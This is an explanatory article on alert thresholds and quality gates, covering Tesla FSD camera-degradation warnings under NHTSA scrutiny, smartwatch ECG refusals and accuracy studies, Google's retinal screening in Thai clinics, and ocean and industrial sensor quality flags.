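A monitor might score image degradation from 0 for a perfect image to 1 for a blind camera, and alert the driver when the score reaches 0.6. The driver would see a warning at 0.61 but not at 0.59, although the two images are practically the same. The warning would be no different at 0.99, when the camera is almost blind.

The lack of a warning below the threshold is just as uninformative. A driver who sees none can't tell whether the score is 0.05 or 0.59, and may assume the cameras are working perfectly.

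Several thresholds in a row can hide more than any one of them. Suppose the detector gives the car ahead a score of 0.49, just under its cut-off of 0.50, while the monitor gives the image 0.59. The detector drops the car and the monitor issues no warning, so the driver sees a clear road on the screen even though both scores were within 0.01 of producing a different result.

A score that hovers around the threshold can also trigger repeated alerts. If it goes from 0.58 to 0.61, back to 0.59 and up to 0.62 in successive seconds, the driver gets two alerts even though conditions have barely changed. Engineers can prevent this by switching the alert on at 0.6 and off only when the score falls below 0.5. At 0.55, the alert is then still on if the image is improving but off if it is getting worse.

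### False alarms and late alarms

If drivers complain about too many false alarms, the obvious remedy is a higher threshold, but a higher threshold also delays the real alarms. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) into thickening fog and its degradation score rises by 0.1 a second. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 delays the alert by two seconds, in which the car travels 60 metres. In general, if $v$ is the speed, $r$ the rate at which the score rises, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ the old and new thresholds, the distance lost is

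$$d = v \cdot \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{r} = 30 \times \frac{0.8 - 0.6}{0.1} = 60 \text{ metres}$$

Those 60 metres can decide whether there is a crash. Suppose a stopped car is hidden in the fog 150 metres ahead when the score reaches 0.6. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, which uses 45 metres, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which takes another 64 metres. If the alert comes at 0.6, the driver stops about 41 metres short of the car. If it comes at 0.8, only 90 metres remain, which leaves 45 for braking, and the driver hits the stopped car at nearly 60 km/h. A driver who needs three seconds to look up and understand the later alert would hit it without braking.

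The extra distance the car travels before the warning depends on how quickly the image gets worse. If the car rounds a bend into low sun and the score rises by 0.5 a second, the same change of threshold adds 12 metres. If fog builds up slowly and the score rises by 0.02 a second, it adds 300 metres, although the driver is then more likely to notice the fog without help.

There is still a good case for high thresholds. Bad images are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. The next table gives invented figures for 10,000 minutes of driving, with the cameras seriously impaired for 10 of them. It assumes at most one alert per minute.

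| | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired minutes with an alert | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Clear minutes with a false alert | 2% | 0.1% |
| False alerts | about 200 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4% | 41% |

At the lower threshold, a driver gets about 23 alerts for every real one and may soon stop reacting to any of them. If the driver ignores half of the real alerts at 0.6 but only one in ten at 0.8, the lower threshold leads to 4.5 useful responses and the higher one to 6.3, even though the higher one misses more of the impaired minutes. With more patient drivers, the lower threshold would produce more useful responses. A company therefore needs to know how drivers respond to repeated alerts to choose a threshold well.

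A false-alarm rate per image can also be misleading. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 1,800 a minute, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 18 of them. Engineers can require every image in a full second to exceed the threshold before the alert goes off. This removes most of the isolated errors, but a car moving at 30 metres a second travels another 30 metres before every real warning.

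NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes false alarms known as "phantom braking", in which Teslas on FSD or simpler driver assistance suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour with nothing in their lane. The investigation covered about 695,000 cars. Many drivers reported the problem on fast roads in sunny weather, with shadows on the road. Some of the braking in Tesla's data coincided with the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

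NHTSA closed that investigation in June 2026 without action. It had identified no collisions, and reported incidents had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 by late June 2026. The agency added that closing the case did not mean it had found there was no defect.

Tesla released software in early 2022 to reduce the unwanted braking. If engineers do this by requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle, the car will brake less often for shadows but may also miss more real vehicles. There is no public evidence that this trade-off contributed to the nine crashes. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list its changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and false braking in poor visibility, including any threshold changes, and to report any increase in missed detections.

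### Warnings with several levels

A system with several thresholds can warn drivers early without sounding a loud alarm each time. In the fog example, the car could show a small symbol at 0.4, sound a chime at 0.6 and tell the driver to take over at 0.8. With the score rising by 0.1 a second, the symbol would appear four seconds, or 120 metres, before the takeover alert. The symbol can have a low threshold because a false one barely disturbs the driver, while the threshold for the more disruptive takeover alert can stay high.

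The car could also respond by itself, for example by slowing down at 0.4. At 20 metres a second instead of 30, it would travel 40 metres instead of 60 during the two-second delay in the earlier example, and its braking distance would fall from 64 metres to 29. But a false alarm would then slow the car unnecessarily, which is what drivers complained about in phantom braking.

Warning levels are of little use if the image fails suddenly. A car that leaves a tunnel and faces the sun may pass 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 within a fraction of a second, so all three warnings appear together. Some other systems give no answer when the input is poor, but driving software has to keep control of a car at motorway speed until the driver takes over or the car has stopped.

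### From a red alert to a yellow one

How a warning looks and sounds also affects whether it works. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the changes and provide any tests of how they affected safety and drivers' ability to recognise when to intervene.

Not Tesla App's *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed* describes a redesign from the end of that year, which may be the same change. Earlier versions sometimes gave several general "degraded" warnings in quick succession, especially in bad weather, and drivers found the sounds distracting. The new message names the obstructed camera. A second notice includes a picture from that camera and advice on clearing the view, and a diagram shows where the camera is on the car. Drivers of the Model 3 and Model Y can swipe the notice away.

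The diagram is an improvement when a camera is dirty, because it shows the driver which one to clean. In glare or fog, the driver has nothing to clean and may have only seconds to respond. A diagram takes time to read, and a driver looking at the road or a phone can easily miss a silent yellow message. A chime would get that driver's attention, but drivers may start to ignore it if it sounds every few minutes in the rain. Only tests with drivers can settle whether missed messages or ignored chimes are the bigger problem, and Tesla has not published any such tests.

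The requests in the NHTSA letter follow a warning from the first trace of fog to the driver's response. The agency wants to know how much time passes:

- from when the obstruction comes into view to when the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to keep FSD running or switch it off
- from first detection to the alert
- from the alert to the moment FSD switches off

With a half-second delay in each of the first three steps, a car moving at 30 metres a second could travel up to 45 metres before the driver has any warning.

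For each type of alert, Tesla has to report the confidence threshold that triggers it, its colour, font size, loudness and duration, and whether drivers can turn it off. NHTSA also wants to know how often two of Tesla's monitoring programs, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", gave correct warnings, gave false warnings, and missed real problems. The agency could use those counts to compare thresholds as in the table above, but with real data.

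For each crash, Tesla must list the alerts about poor visibility and the time between the last one and the impact. The list must distinguish visual alerts, visual alerts with sound, and alerts that the driver does not see. These details could help to locate the fault. If the software recorded a hidden alert ten seconds before a crash, the monitor had detected the problem and the failure lay in what the car showed the driver. If it recorded no alerts, the monitor had failed or its threshold was too high.

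NHTSA is also concerned with what drivers believe before any alert appears. It thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could not handle the conditions or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. It has asked Tesla how well owners understand the system's limits in poor visibility, and whether 15 public statements by the company and Musk suggest more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has little reason to take a yellow message seriously, or to wonder why no message has appeared in thick fog.

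## Heart monitors and eye cameras that refuse poor recordings

Many medical classifiers have a quality gate, a rule that withholds a classification when the input is too poor. A heart monitor can do this because the user can usually try again, whereas a car in thick fog has to keep steering. Researchers have studied quality gates in smartwatches that check for an irregular heartbeat and in a Google system that screened for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics.

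### What a smartwatch can return

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. A standard hospital ECG shows it from 12 angles, while a watch records a single angle for 30 seconds, between the wrist and a finger of the other hand. The watch's classifier looks for atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper and lower chambers beat out of step and the pulse becomes irregular. The condition raises the risk of stroke, and many people who have it don't notice it.

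Apple lists these results for its watch:

- **Sinus rhythm:** a regular beat, between 50 and 100 beats a minute.
- **Atrial fibrillation:** an irregular beat. Version 1 of the app can check for it between 50 and 120 beats a minute, and version 2 between 50 and 150.
- **Low or high heart rate:** the heart rate is outside the range for that check.
- **Inconclusive:** the app can't classify the recording. The user may have a pacemaker, another rhythm disorder or, in a small percentage of people, a body that produces too weak a signal at the wrist.
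- **Poor recording (version 2):** the user may have moved, worn the watch loosely or on a wet wrist, or sat near an electrical device.

Version 1 could also return "inconclusive" for a loose watch, or for a heart rate between 100 and 120 without atrial fibrillation. The newer label is more useful because it separates problems the user can fix from those the user can't. A recording of a very fast heartbeat can be clean, but the app still withholds an answer because the heart rate is outside the range it is meant to classify, and tightening the strap won't change that.

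### How to compute a signal-quality index

A signal-quality index is a number, often between 0 and 1, that measures how usable a recording is. Watch makers keep their formulas secret, but engineers have several standard ways to compute an index from the waveform.

The first compares the heartbeats in a recording with each other. Each beat produces a tall spike. The program finds the spikes, cuts out a short stretch of signal around each, and averages these stretches into a template. It then calculates the correlation $r_i$ of each beat with the template, which is 1 for an identical shape and near 0 for an unrelated one. The index is the average over all $n$ beats:

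$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

Suppose a recording has 36 beats. If 30 of them have a correlation of 0.95 and arm movement has lowered the other six to 0.35, the index is 0.85. With 12 distorted beats, it falls to 0.75, and a gate with a threshold of 0.80 would refuse the recording. Atrial fibrillation changes the time between the spikes much more than their shape, so a clean recording of it can still have a high index. Some other disorders produce oddly shaped beats, which lower the index even without noise.

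Another index compares the signal's energy at different frequencies. Much of a spike's energy lies between about 5 and 15 cycles a second, while noise from tense muscles extends to higher frequencies. The program divides the energy between 5 and 15 cycles a second by the energy between 5 and 40, and a low result suggests muscle noise. Breathing and movement cause slow drift at less than one cycle a second, which is below the range this index measures, so the program needs a separate check for it.

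A program can also run two spike detectors that react differently to noise. If one finds 34 beats, the other finds 38, and 30 of these match, they have found 42 different beats in total, so their agreement is 30/42, or 0.71. On a clean recording, the agreement would be close to 1.

The gate compares one or more of these numbers with thresholds. Engineers can instead train a classifier to recognise bad recordings as a separate class. *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence algorithm offering cross-platform detection* (Mannhart, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network from the company Cardiologs that can output "noise" as well as heart rhythms. The software filters out slow drift and high-frequency disturbances before classification.

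Filtering can make a recording look better than it is. In *Diagnostic performance of single-lead electrocardiograms from the Apple watch and CART ring*, Briosa e Gala, Sharp and colleagues (2025) point out that heavy filtering in wearable devices obscures the small wave before each spike. Doctors need this wave to identify some other rhythm disorders. A quality index computed after filtering could be high even though the wave is missing.

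### The BASEL Wearable Study

In *Clinical Validation of 5 Direct-to-Consumer Wearable Smart Devices to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* (2023), Diego Mannhart and colleagues tested five devices on 201 patients at the University Hospital of Basel. The patients had come for heart procedures, and 31% had atrial fibrillation at the time. Each patient had a 12-lead ECG, then a 30-second recording on each device. Two cardiologists read the recordings without knowing which device had made them, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Smart Device Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (2023), and a third settled disagreements.

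A second analysis covered the 117 patients who had recordings from all five devices. Mannhart and colleagues calculated accuracy first without the inconclusive recordings and then with all of them counted as errors.

| Device | Inconclusive, 201 patients | Inconclusive, 117 patients | Accuracy without them | Accuracy counting them as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch 6 | 18% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
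| Samsung Galaxy Watch 3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 80% |
| Fitbit Sense | 21% | 19% | 99% | 80% |
| AliveCor KardiaMobile | 26% | 23% | 99% | 76% |
| Withings ScanWatch | 24% | 26% | 95% | 71% |

The Fitbit and the KardiaMobile gave the most accurate answers, but the Apple Watch gave a right answer to the most patients.

Most of the refused recordings were not bad data. The devices reported low quality as the reason for only 13% of the refusals, a slow heartbeat for 20%, and a fast one for 8%. They gave no reason for the other 59%. The devices had refused about a fifth of the recordings, but in the full study cardiologists could determine the rhythm in all but 14 of 969. Those 969 are probably nearly all the recordings, since 201 patients with five devices each would produce 1,005.

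The Cardiologs network refused only 1% to 4% of the same recordings, and 96% to 99% of its answers were right. Even with refusals counted as errors, its accuracy was 93% to 98%. Three of the paper's authors worked for Cardiologs. Staff also helped the patients make the recordings, so results at home may be worse. The network classified nearly all the recordings using only the PDF files that the devices exported, without the raw measurements. The signals must therefore have contained enough information, and the devices were limited mainly by their own software.

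### Coverage and error

Suppose 1,000 people each make one recording. The gate refuses 200, and the classifier gets 98% of the other 800 right. That makes 784 correct answers, 16 wrong ones and 200 people without an answer. The advertised accuracy is 98%, but only 78.4% of users get a correct answer.

Coverage is the share of inputs for which a system gives an answer, here 80%. If $c$ is the coverage and $a$ the accuracy of the answers given, the share of all users who get a right answer is

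$$c \times a = 0.80 \times 0.98 = 0.784$$

The Apple Watch's results in Basel were close to these invented figures. If refusals count as errors, the watch correctly classified 85% of the patients with atrial fibrillation and 75% of those without it, or about 78% overall.

Neither figure is enough by itself. The 98% shows how far to trust an answer the watch gives. The 78.4% is the chance that a new user will get a right answer, but it counts a refusal as a mistake, even though a user who sees "poor recording" knows there is no result. Apple states that its trial accuracy applies to "the classifiable results" and warns that refusals may be more common in everyday use.

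A looser gate raises coverage but usually lets in more errors. In the example, suppose the classifier would correctly classify 90% of the best 120 refused recordings and 60% of the worst 80.

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 784 | 16 | 200 | 98.0% |
| 92% | 892 | 28 | 80 | 97.0% |
| 100% | 940 | 60 | 0 | 94.0% |

The best setting depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Opening the gate to the 120 better recordings replaces 120 refusals with 108 right answers and 12 wrong ones. This is worth it if a wrong answer is less than ten times as costly as a refusal. For the worst 80, it is worth it only if a wrong answer is less than 2.5 times as costly. In general, if a wrong answer costs $w$ times as much as a refusal and the probability of error is $e$, the gate should refuse when

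$$e \times w > 1$$

A gate that follows this rule needs an estimate of $e$ for each recording. A signal-quality index doesn't provide one, so engineers have to measure how often the classifier is wrong at each level of the index. They also need to know how much a refusal inconveniences the person being tested, who may lose half a minute fixing a loose strap or a day travelling to see a specialist.

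A better classifier can raise coverage without this trade-off. Briosa e Gala and colleagues compared an Apple Watch with a ring that sends its recordings to a server for analysis. They tested 483 heart patients at three British hospitals, with a wider mix of rhythms than most earlier studies. The watch refused 20.1% of recordings and the ring 1.9%, yet their answers were about equally accurate, at 88.9% and 89.2%. If refusals count as errors, the watch was right for only 71.0% of patients. The ring correctly identified the rhythm in 81% of the cases the watch refused.

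That study used version 1 of Apple's app. Briosa e Gala and colleagues report that, in Apple's own tests, version 1 refused 12.2% of recordings and version 2 refused 7.1%. Independent studies have consistently found higher rates than Apple did.

### Which recordings the gate refuses

If the gate refuses sick people more often than healthy ones, accuracy figures that leave out refusals can be very misleading. Lambert, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of a spot-check ECG for the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation*, tested a wrist device made by Masimo, which employed several of the authors. Of 165 people with atrial fibrillation, the device recognised 148, wrongly gave one a normal result and left 16 unclassified. The reported sensitivity, the share of sick people whom a test identifies, leaves out the 16:

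$$\frac{148}{149} = 99.3\% \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{148}{165} = 89.7\%$$

The device left only one of the 169 people with a normal rhythm unclassified, so an "unclassified" result was itself a sign of atrial fibrillation in this group. The paper reports both percentages, but a reader who sees only the first would expect the device to miss one case in 149, even though about one in ten cases got no diagnosis.

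In *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside the hospital. They asked patients to record an ECG every day for a year after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. Specialists reviewed the first 1,093 Apple Watch recordings that patients sent in. The watch had refused to classify 342 of them, or 31%. Atrial fibrillation appeared in 52% of those, and in 57% of the recordings that the watch had labelled "high heart rate". Patients more often sent in recordings that worried them, so these figures overstate the problem. The study's totals imply that the watch refused to classify about 13% of all recordings.

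A user who takes "inconclusive" to mean "probably fine" could miss atrial fibrillation, the disease the watch is supposed to find. Apple advises users to see a doctor about any symptoms, whatever the result, which partly addresses this risk, but many people with atrial fibrillation have no symptoms.

Age may also matter. Wouters, Gruwez and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Consumer Wearable Devices for Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, tested two ECG devices and two phone apps on 122 patients. People whose ECG recordings were too poor to use had a median age of 74, compared with 68 for the others. Lack of experience with digital technology did not explain the poor recordings. Lambert and colleagues also found that people with inconclusive results were older, with an average age of 73 compared with 56 for the others. But 16 of the 17 inconclusive results came from people with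 atrial fibrillation, whose average age was 74, so the difference may reflect the disease rather than age. Wouters and colleagues did not find more refusals among patients with atrial fibrillation.

The refusal rate also varies from person to person. In *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation*, a study from January 2026, the watch returned 185 inconclusive results in 3,604 home recordings, about 5%. For half the participants the rate was at most 2.4%, but for a quarter it was 10.8% or more. The average coverage of 95% therefore overstates how often the watch can classify recordings from some people. These users can at least see that they have no result, whereas the patients whose pulse oximeters showed too much oxygen couldn't see that the readings were wrong.

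### Trying again

The simplest reply to complaints about refusals is that the user can repeat the recording. Apple tells users with a "poor recording" to rest their arms, tighten the strap, dry the wrist and move away from plugged-in devices, which takes a minute or two and often works. Wouters and colleagues allowed up to three attempts, and the Apple Watch failed to get a usable recording from only 4 of the 122 patients. In the study by Ahluwalia and colleagues, patients recorded again the same day after 89% of refusals, and the watch classified 69% of the repeats.

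Repetition works less well if the cause is the heart itself. Imagine a person with an unusual rhythm that belongs to none of the watch's classes. Each time, the watch refuses with a probability of 80%, wrongly reports atrial fibrillation with 10% and wrongly reports a normal rhythm with 10%. If the person keeps trying until an answer appears, up to three times, the probability of a false report of atrial fibrillation is

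$$0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.10 + 0.80^2 \times 0.10 = 0.244$$

The risk of a false alarm has more than doubled, although the gate has not changed. In a Dutch study of the Apple Watch, cited by Briosa e Gala and colleagues, repeated recordings led to fewer refusals but also to lower accuracy and more false positives. The advice to try again should therefore depend on why the recording was refused. Another attempt makes sense if the strap was loose, but a doctor should look at the waveform after several inconclusive results from clean recordings.

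### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Nurses in Thai clinics photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to an eye specialist. Results could take up to ten weeks, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Google's classifier was supposed to produce a result in ten minutes, and its accuracy in the laboratory had been about 90%.

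For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses over eight months at eleven clinics using the system in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. The system's strict quality gate refused 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months.

Poor lighting was one of the main causes of refused images. A camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which shrinks in a bright room, so less light gets in and parts of the picture come out dark or blurred. Only two of the eleven clinics had a special screening room that staff could darken. Nurses had worked under these conditions for years, and a human reader could often use the pictures anyway. One nurse told the researchers that some of the images the system refused were blurry but readable.

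The MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* describes how nurses tried to get around the gate by retaking photographs and sometimes editing refused images, but the room was still too bright. Slow internet connections added to the delay, because the software had to upload every picture before it could respond.

If the system still refused the picture, the study's rules required the nurse to refer the patient to an eye specialist at another site, on another day. This was a burden for patients without a car or with a job they couldn't easily leave, and some of them had healthy eyes. The share of patients affected may also have been higher than 21%, because each patient has two eyes. If one refused image was enough for a referral, the share could be anywhere from 21%, if both eyes always failed together, to 42%, if they never did.

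The prospect of a hospital visit also put people off the screening. Some nurses advised against taking part in the study because they feared it would cause patients unnecessary hardship. One nurse estimated that 40% to 50% of patients declined because they thought they would have to go to the hospital. The system never receives images from people who decline, so the share of images it refuses does not include them.

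The researchers changed the rules during the project. Specialists would now review refused images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether a visit was necessary, as Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* explains. The classifier still gave no result for these images, but a specialist might be able to read them, and the patient could stay at home in the meantime.

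A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave nurses results and referral advice immediately, and regional specialists later checked every image as a safety measure. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. It led to referrals for 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines eye disease, poor vision and ungradable images, so it does not show whether the gate refused fewer pictures than before. The study also overlapped with the earlier fieldwork, so its results can't be read as a simple before-and-after comparison.

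### Do the gates do their job?

In the British smartwatch study, cardiologists graded every recording and rated 78% of those from the Apple Watch as high quality. Of the recordings the watch refused, 51% also had this top grade. These percentages imply that the watch refused roughly 13% of the high-quality recordings and 45% of the rest. The gate did respond to quality, but it also blocked many recordings that a person could read easily.

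The watch's classifications look reliable regardless of the recording's grade. By the same calculation, it was right on about 88% of the high-quality recordings it classified and about 54 of the 58 poorer ones. The second group is small, but it gives no sign that the watch accepted bad recordings and mislabeled them.

The gate still turns a range of quality into a yes or no, much as Tesla's camera alert does, so a result from a recording that barely passes looks like any other. A device could show the signal-quality index beside the result, or at least mark borderline recordings as "fair". This would have made little difference in the British data, where the poorer recordings that passed were about as reliable as the others. It could help more on a device that accepts worse recordings.

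A refusal does less harm if the device keeps the recording. The Apple Watch saves the waveform whatever the result, and the user can send it to a doctor as a PDF. Guidelines already require a physician to review a wearable recording before diagnosing atrial fibrillation, according to *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, a review from October 2026. In the British study, cardiologists reading only the watch's waveforms recognised 95% of atrial fibrillation cases. They also correctly identified the rhythm in 74 of the 97 recordings the watch had refused.

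Other doctors may do less well. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, published in June 2026, 196 primary-care doctors recognised only 74% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation. Noise in the signal made mistakes more likely, but a wrong automatic label had a much stronger effect, raising the odds of a mistake about 32-fold. Some of that effect may be because recordings that software misreads are also harder for people to read. Still, the result suggests that a doctor may be better off with a noisy recording marked "inconclusive" than with the same recording and a confident wrong diagnosis.

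## Quality flags on ocean and industrial sensors

A heart monitor's signal-quality index serves one device and one classifier, but oceanographers have to check their data without knowing who will use it. A buoy's temperature readings may go to a fishing forecast, a climate archive or a classifier that nobody has built yet, so the checks can't rely on a classifier's output. The operator attaches a quality flag to each reading, a code that shows whether the reading passed the checks.

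In the United States, the common rules come from QARTOD (Quality Assurance/Quality Control of Real-Time Oceanographic Data), a project that several government agencies started in 2003. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System (IOOS) publishes its manuals. IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Oceanographic Data Quality Control Flags* (2020) lists five flags:

- 1: pass
- 2: not evaluated
- 3: suspect or of high interest
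- 4: fail
- 9: missing data

Each test produces its own flag, and the reading's primary flag is the worst of them. IOOS discourages using flag 2 ("not evaluated") because one of the project's principles is that every real-time observation must come with a description of its quality.

### The tests

IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Quality Control of In-situ Temperature and Salinity Data* (2020) describes 13 tests, five of which are enough to show the method. Operators choose their own thresholds, so the numbers here are the manual's examples. $T_n$ is the newest reading, $T_{n-1}$ is the one before it, and so on.

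- **Gap:** fail if the newest reading is more than an hour old.
- **Range:** fail if the reading is outside the sensor's limits, and suspect if it is outside narrower limits chosen by the operator. One set of limits for seawater is −2.5 to 40 °C.
- **Spike:** compare a reading with the average of its two neighbours, $\lvert T_{n-1} - (T_{n-2} + T_n)/2 \rvert$. Suspect if the difference is above 3 °C, fail if it is above 8 °C.
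- **Rate of change:** suspect if $\lvert T_n - T_{n-1} \rvert$ is more than three times the standard deviation of the previous 25 hours.
- **Flat line:** suspect if the three newest readings are equal to within 0.05 °C, fail if the five newest are. (The manual's sample code needs one more repeat than its text. The example below follows the text.)

The table applies these tests to invented hourly readings from a coastal buoy in spring. The operator's range is 5 to 25 °C. For simplicity, the standard deviation stays at 0.4 °C, so the rate-of-change test flags any step above 1.2 °C.

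| Time | Reading (°C) | Range | Spike | Rate of change | Flat line | Primary flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | 14.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 02:00 | 14.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 03:00 | 19.1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 04:00 | 14.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 05:00 | 14.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 06:00 | none | – | – | – | – | 9 |
| 07:00 | 14.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 08:00 | 15.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
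| 09:00 | 15.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10:00 | 15.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 11:00 | 15.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 12:00 | 15.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The reading at 03:00 is 4.65 °C above the average of its neighbours, so the spike test marks it suspect. The rate-of-change test also flags the normal reading at 04:00, because it measures the step between two readings, which doesn't show which one is wrong. The gap test fails just after 06:00, when the newest reading becomes more than an hour old. The other tests skip the gap and compare the readings on either side. At 12:00 the spike test has no result yet because it needs the 13:00 reading.

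Suppose a temperature sensor stuck at 15.1 °C at 08:00, and cold water has since risen from the deep (upwelling), so the real temperature at noon is 9 °C. The range test passes the reading because 15.1 °C is ordinary for the site. Only the flat-line test, which checks for readings that stay the same for too long, reveals the fault. A classifier trained to label the water "normal", "upwelling" or "heatwave" would output "normal" with a confidence of, say, 0.97, because the reading closely resembles its normal training examples.

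The flat-line test needs time, though. The readings at 08:00 and 09:00 keep their flag of 1, because operators are not supposed to change flags afterwards, so anyone who used the data at 09:30 had no warning. If the buoy reported every five minutes, the test would fail the sensor after 20 minutes instead of four hours. But calm water can stay within 0.05 °C for 20 minutes, so the test would also raise more false alarms.

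Readings from a sensor wrapped in debris may still vary slightly, for example between 15.0 and 15.2 °C, which can be enough to pass the flat-line test. For this case, IOOS suggests another test that flags a reading if the temperature has varied by less than 0.5 °C over 12 hours.

A flag of 1 means only that a reading passed the tests the operator ran. The gap and range tests are required, but the flat-line test is only "strongly recommended". The Ocean Observatories Initiative (OOI), a US network of ocean instruments, planned to introduce the required tests first and review the others later, according to its undated *Quality Control* page. A network running only the required tests would give the stuck reading a 1. Users therefore need to know which tests an operator ran and what thresholds it used. IOOS requires operators to publish both.

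### Slow drift and real extremes

Marine growth gradually coats sensors and changes their readings. IOOS warns that automatic real-time tests most likely can't detect this drift, and that operators usually notice it only when they replace the sensor. For example, if a thermometer's error grows by 0.02 °C a day, it reads 2 °C too high after 100 days, but it still passes all five tests because the error grows by less than 0.001 °C between hourly readings.

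A second sensor could reveal the drift if it were in the same place and technicians serviced the two at different times. This is often too expensive, and sensors a few hundred metres apart, or less than 10 metres apart in depth, can measure very different water. The manual's test for neighbouring sensors wouldn't help with drift because it flags a sudden change at one sensor that is missing at the other, so someone would have to compare the two sensors' temperatures directly.

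The tests also flag real events. In the flags manual, IOOS gives the example of a summer thunderstorm with winds outside the expected range. Software that automatically deletes these readings also deletes the record of the storm. This is why flag 3 means "suspect or of high interest", and why the rate-of-change test never assigns flag 4.

If the buoy's sensor had been working and had recorded the start of the upwelling as a fall from 15.1 to 10.6 °C in an hour, the rate-of-change test would have given the reading a 3, just as it did for the false spike at 03:00. A classifier that withheld its answer for every 3 would give no answer at the start of the event it was built to find. The spike test could help an hour later, when the next reading arrived. If that reading was 10.4 °C, the 10.6 °C reading would be only 2.15 °C from the average of its neighbours and would pass. If it was 15.0 °C,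 the difference would be 4.45 °C and the test would mark the 10.6 °C reading suspect.

A second measurement can show sooner whether a temperature change is real. Many of these instruments also measure the water's electrical conductivity, which depends on its temperature and salt content. A real fall in temperature usually changes the conductivity reading too, but a faulty thermometer does not. One of the manual's suggested tests flags a jump in temperature only if a second variable, such as conductivity or salinity, does not jump too. Conductivity is the safer choice because the instruments calculate salinity partly from temperature, so a faulty thermometer also distorts the salinity. In 2020, IOOS doubted that anyone was running such tests in real time.

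### Status codes in industry

Factories and power plants also have to pass readings from many sensors to programs that know little about them. OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture) is an industrial standard for this. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, part of the standard, each value can come with:

- a status code, which is good, uncertain or bad, often with a more specific reason
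- a source timestamp, which should show when the value or its status last changed
- a server timestamp, which shows when the server received the value or last knew it to be accurate

If the status is bad, the server normally sends no value. Programs that receive the data must at least check whether the status is good, uncertain or bad before using a value.

OPC UA status codes describe whether the equipment could supply the value. If a stuck thermometer does not detect its own fault, its status can remain "good", so an engineer would still need something like the flat-line test to catch it. A server that doesn't support status codes must also return "good". A value marked "good" in OPC UA may therefore never have been checked, while QARTOD has a separate flag for unchecked values.

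The two timestamps can be hours apart. In the standard's example, a device checks a value every half second but last reported a change three minutes ago. The server timestamp keeps advancing in half-second steps because the server still treats the value as accurate. With the stuck thermometer, the source timestamp would still be 08:00 at noon, but the server timestamp would be 12:00. A screen that showed only the server timestamp would make the reading look new. But an old source timestamp doesn't prove a fault, since a tank held at a constant temperature would have one too.

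The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* allows a server that loses its connection to a sensor to keep sending the last good value with the status "uncertain". The server timestamp then shows when the server last checked the connection, and the time when the value was last known to be true is no longer available. If a technician disconnects an input and types in a number, the status is still "good", with "local override" as the reason. A program that checks only for "good" will treat the typed number as a measurement.

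### How flags get lost

Averaging can hide faults. The buoy's 11 readings average 15.2 °C, and the six with a primary flag of 1 average 14.7 °C. Both are normal spring temperatures, so a reader can't tell from the 15.2 °C average that it includes a false spike and readings from a stuck sensor.

Under the OPC UA rules in the OPC Foundation's *5 Aggregate specific usage of Services*, an ordinary average uses only the good values and gets a status based on how many there were. With the default settings in the OPC Foundation's *4.2.1 General*, any mix of good and bad readings produces an "uncertain" average, whether nine in ten were good or only one. If engineers change the settings to require only 80% good readings, an average that leaves out two bad readings in ten has the status "good". To get the percentage of good data or the worst status in the interval, a program has to make a separate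 request.

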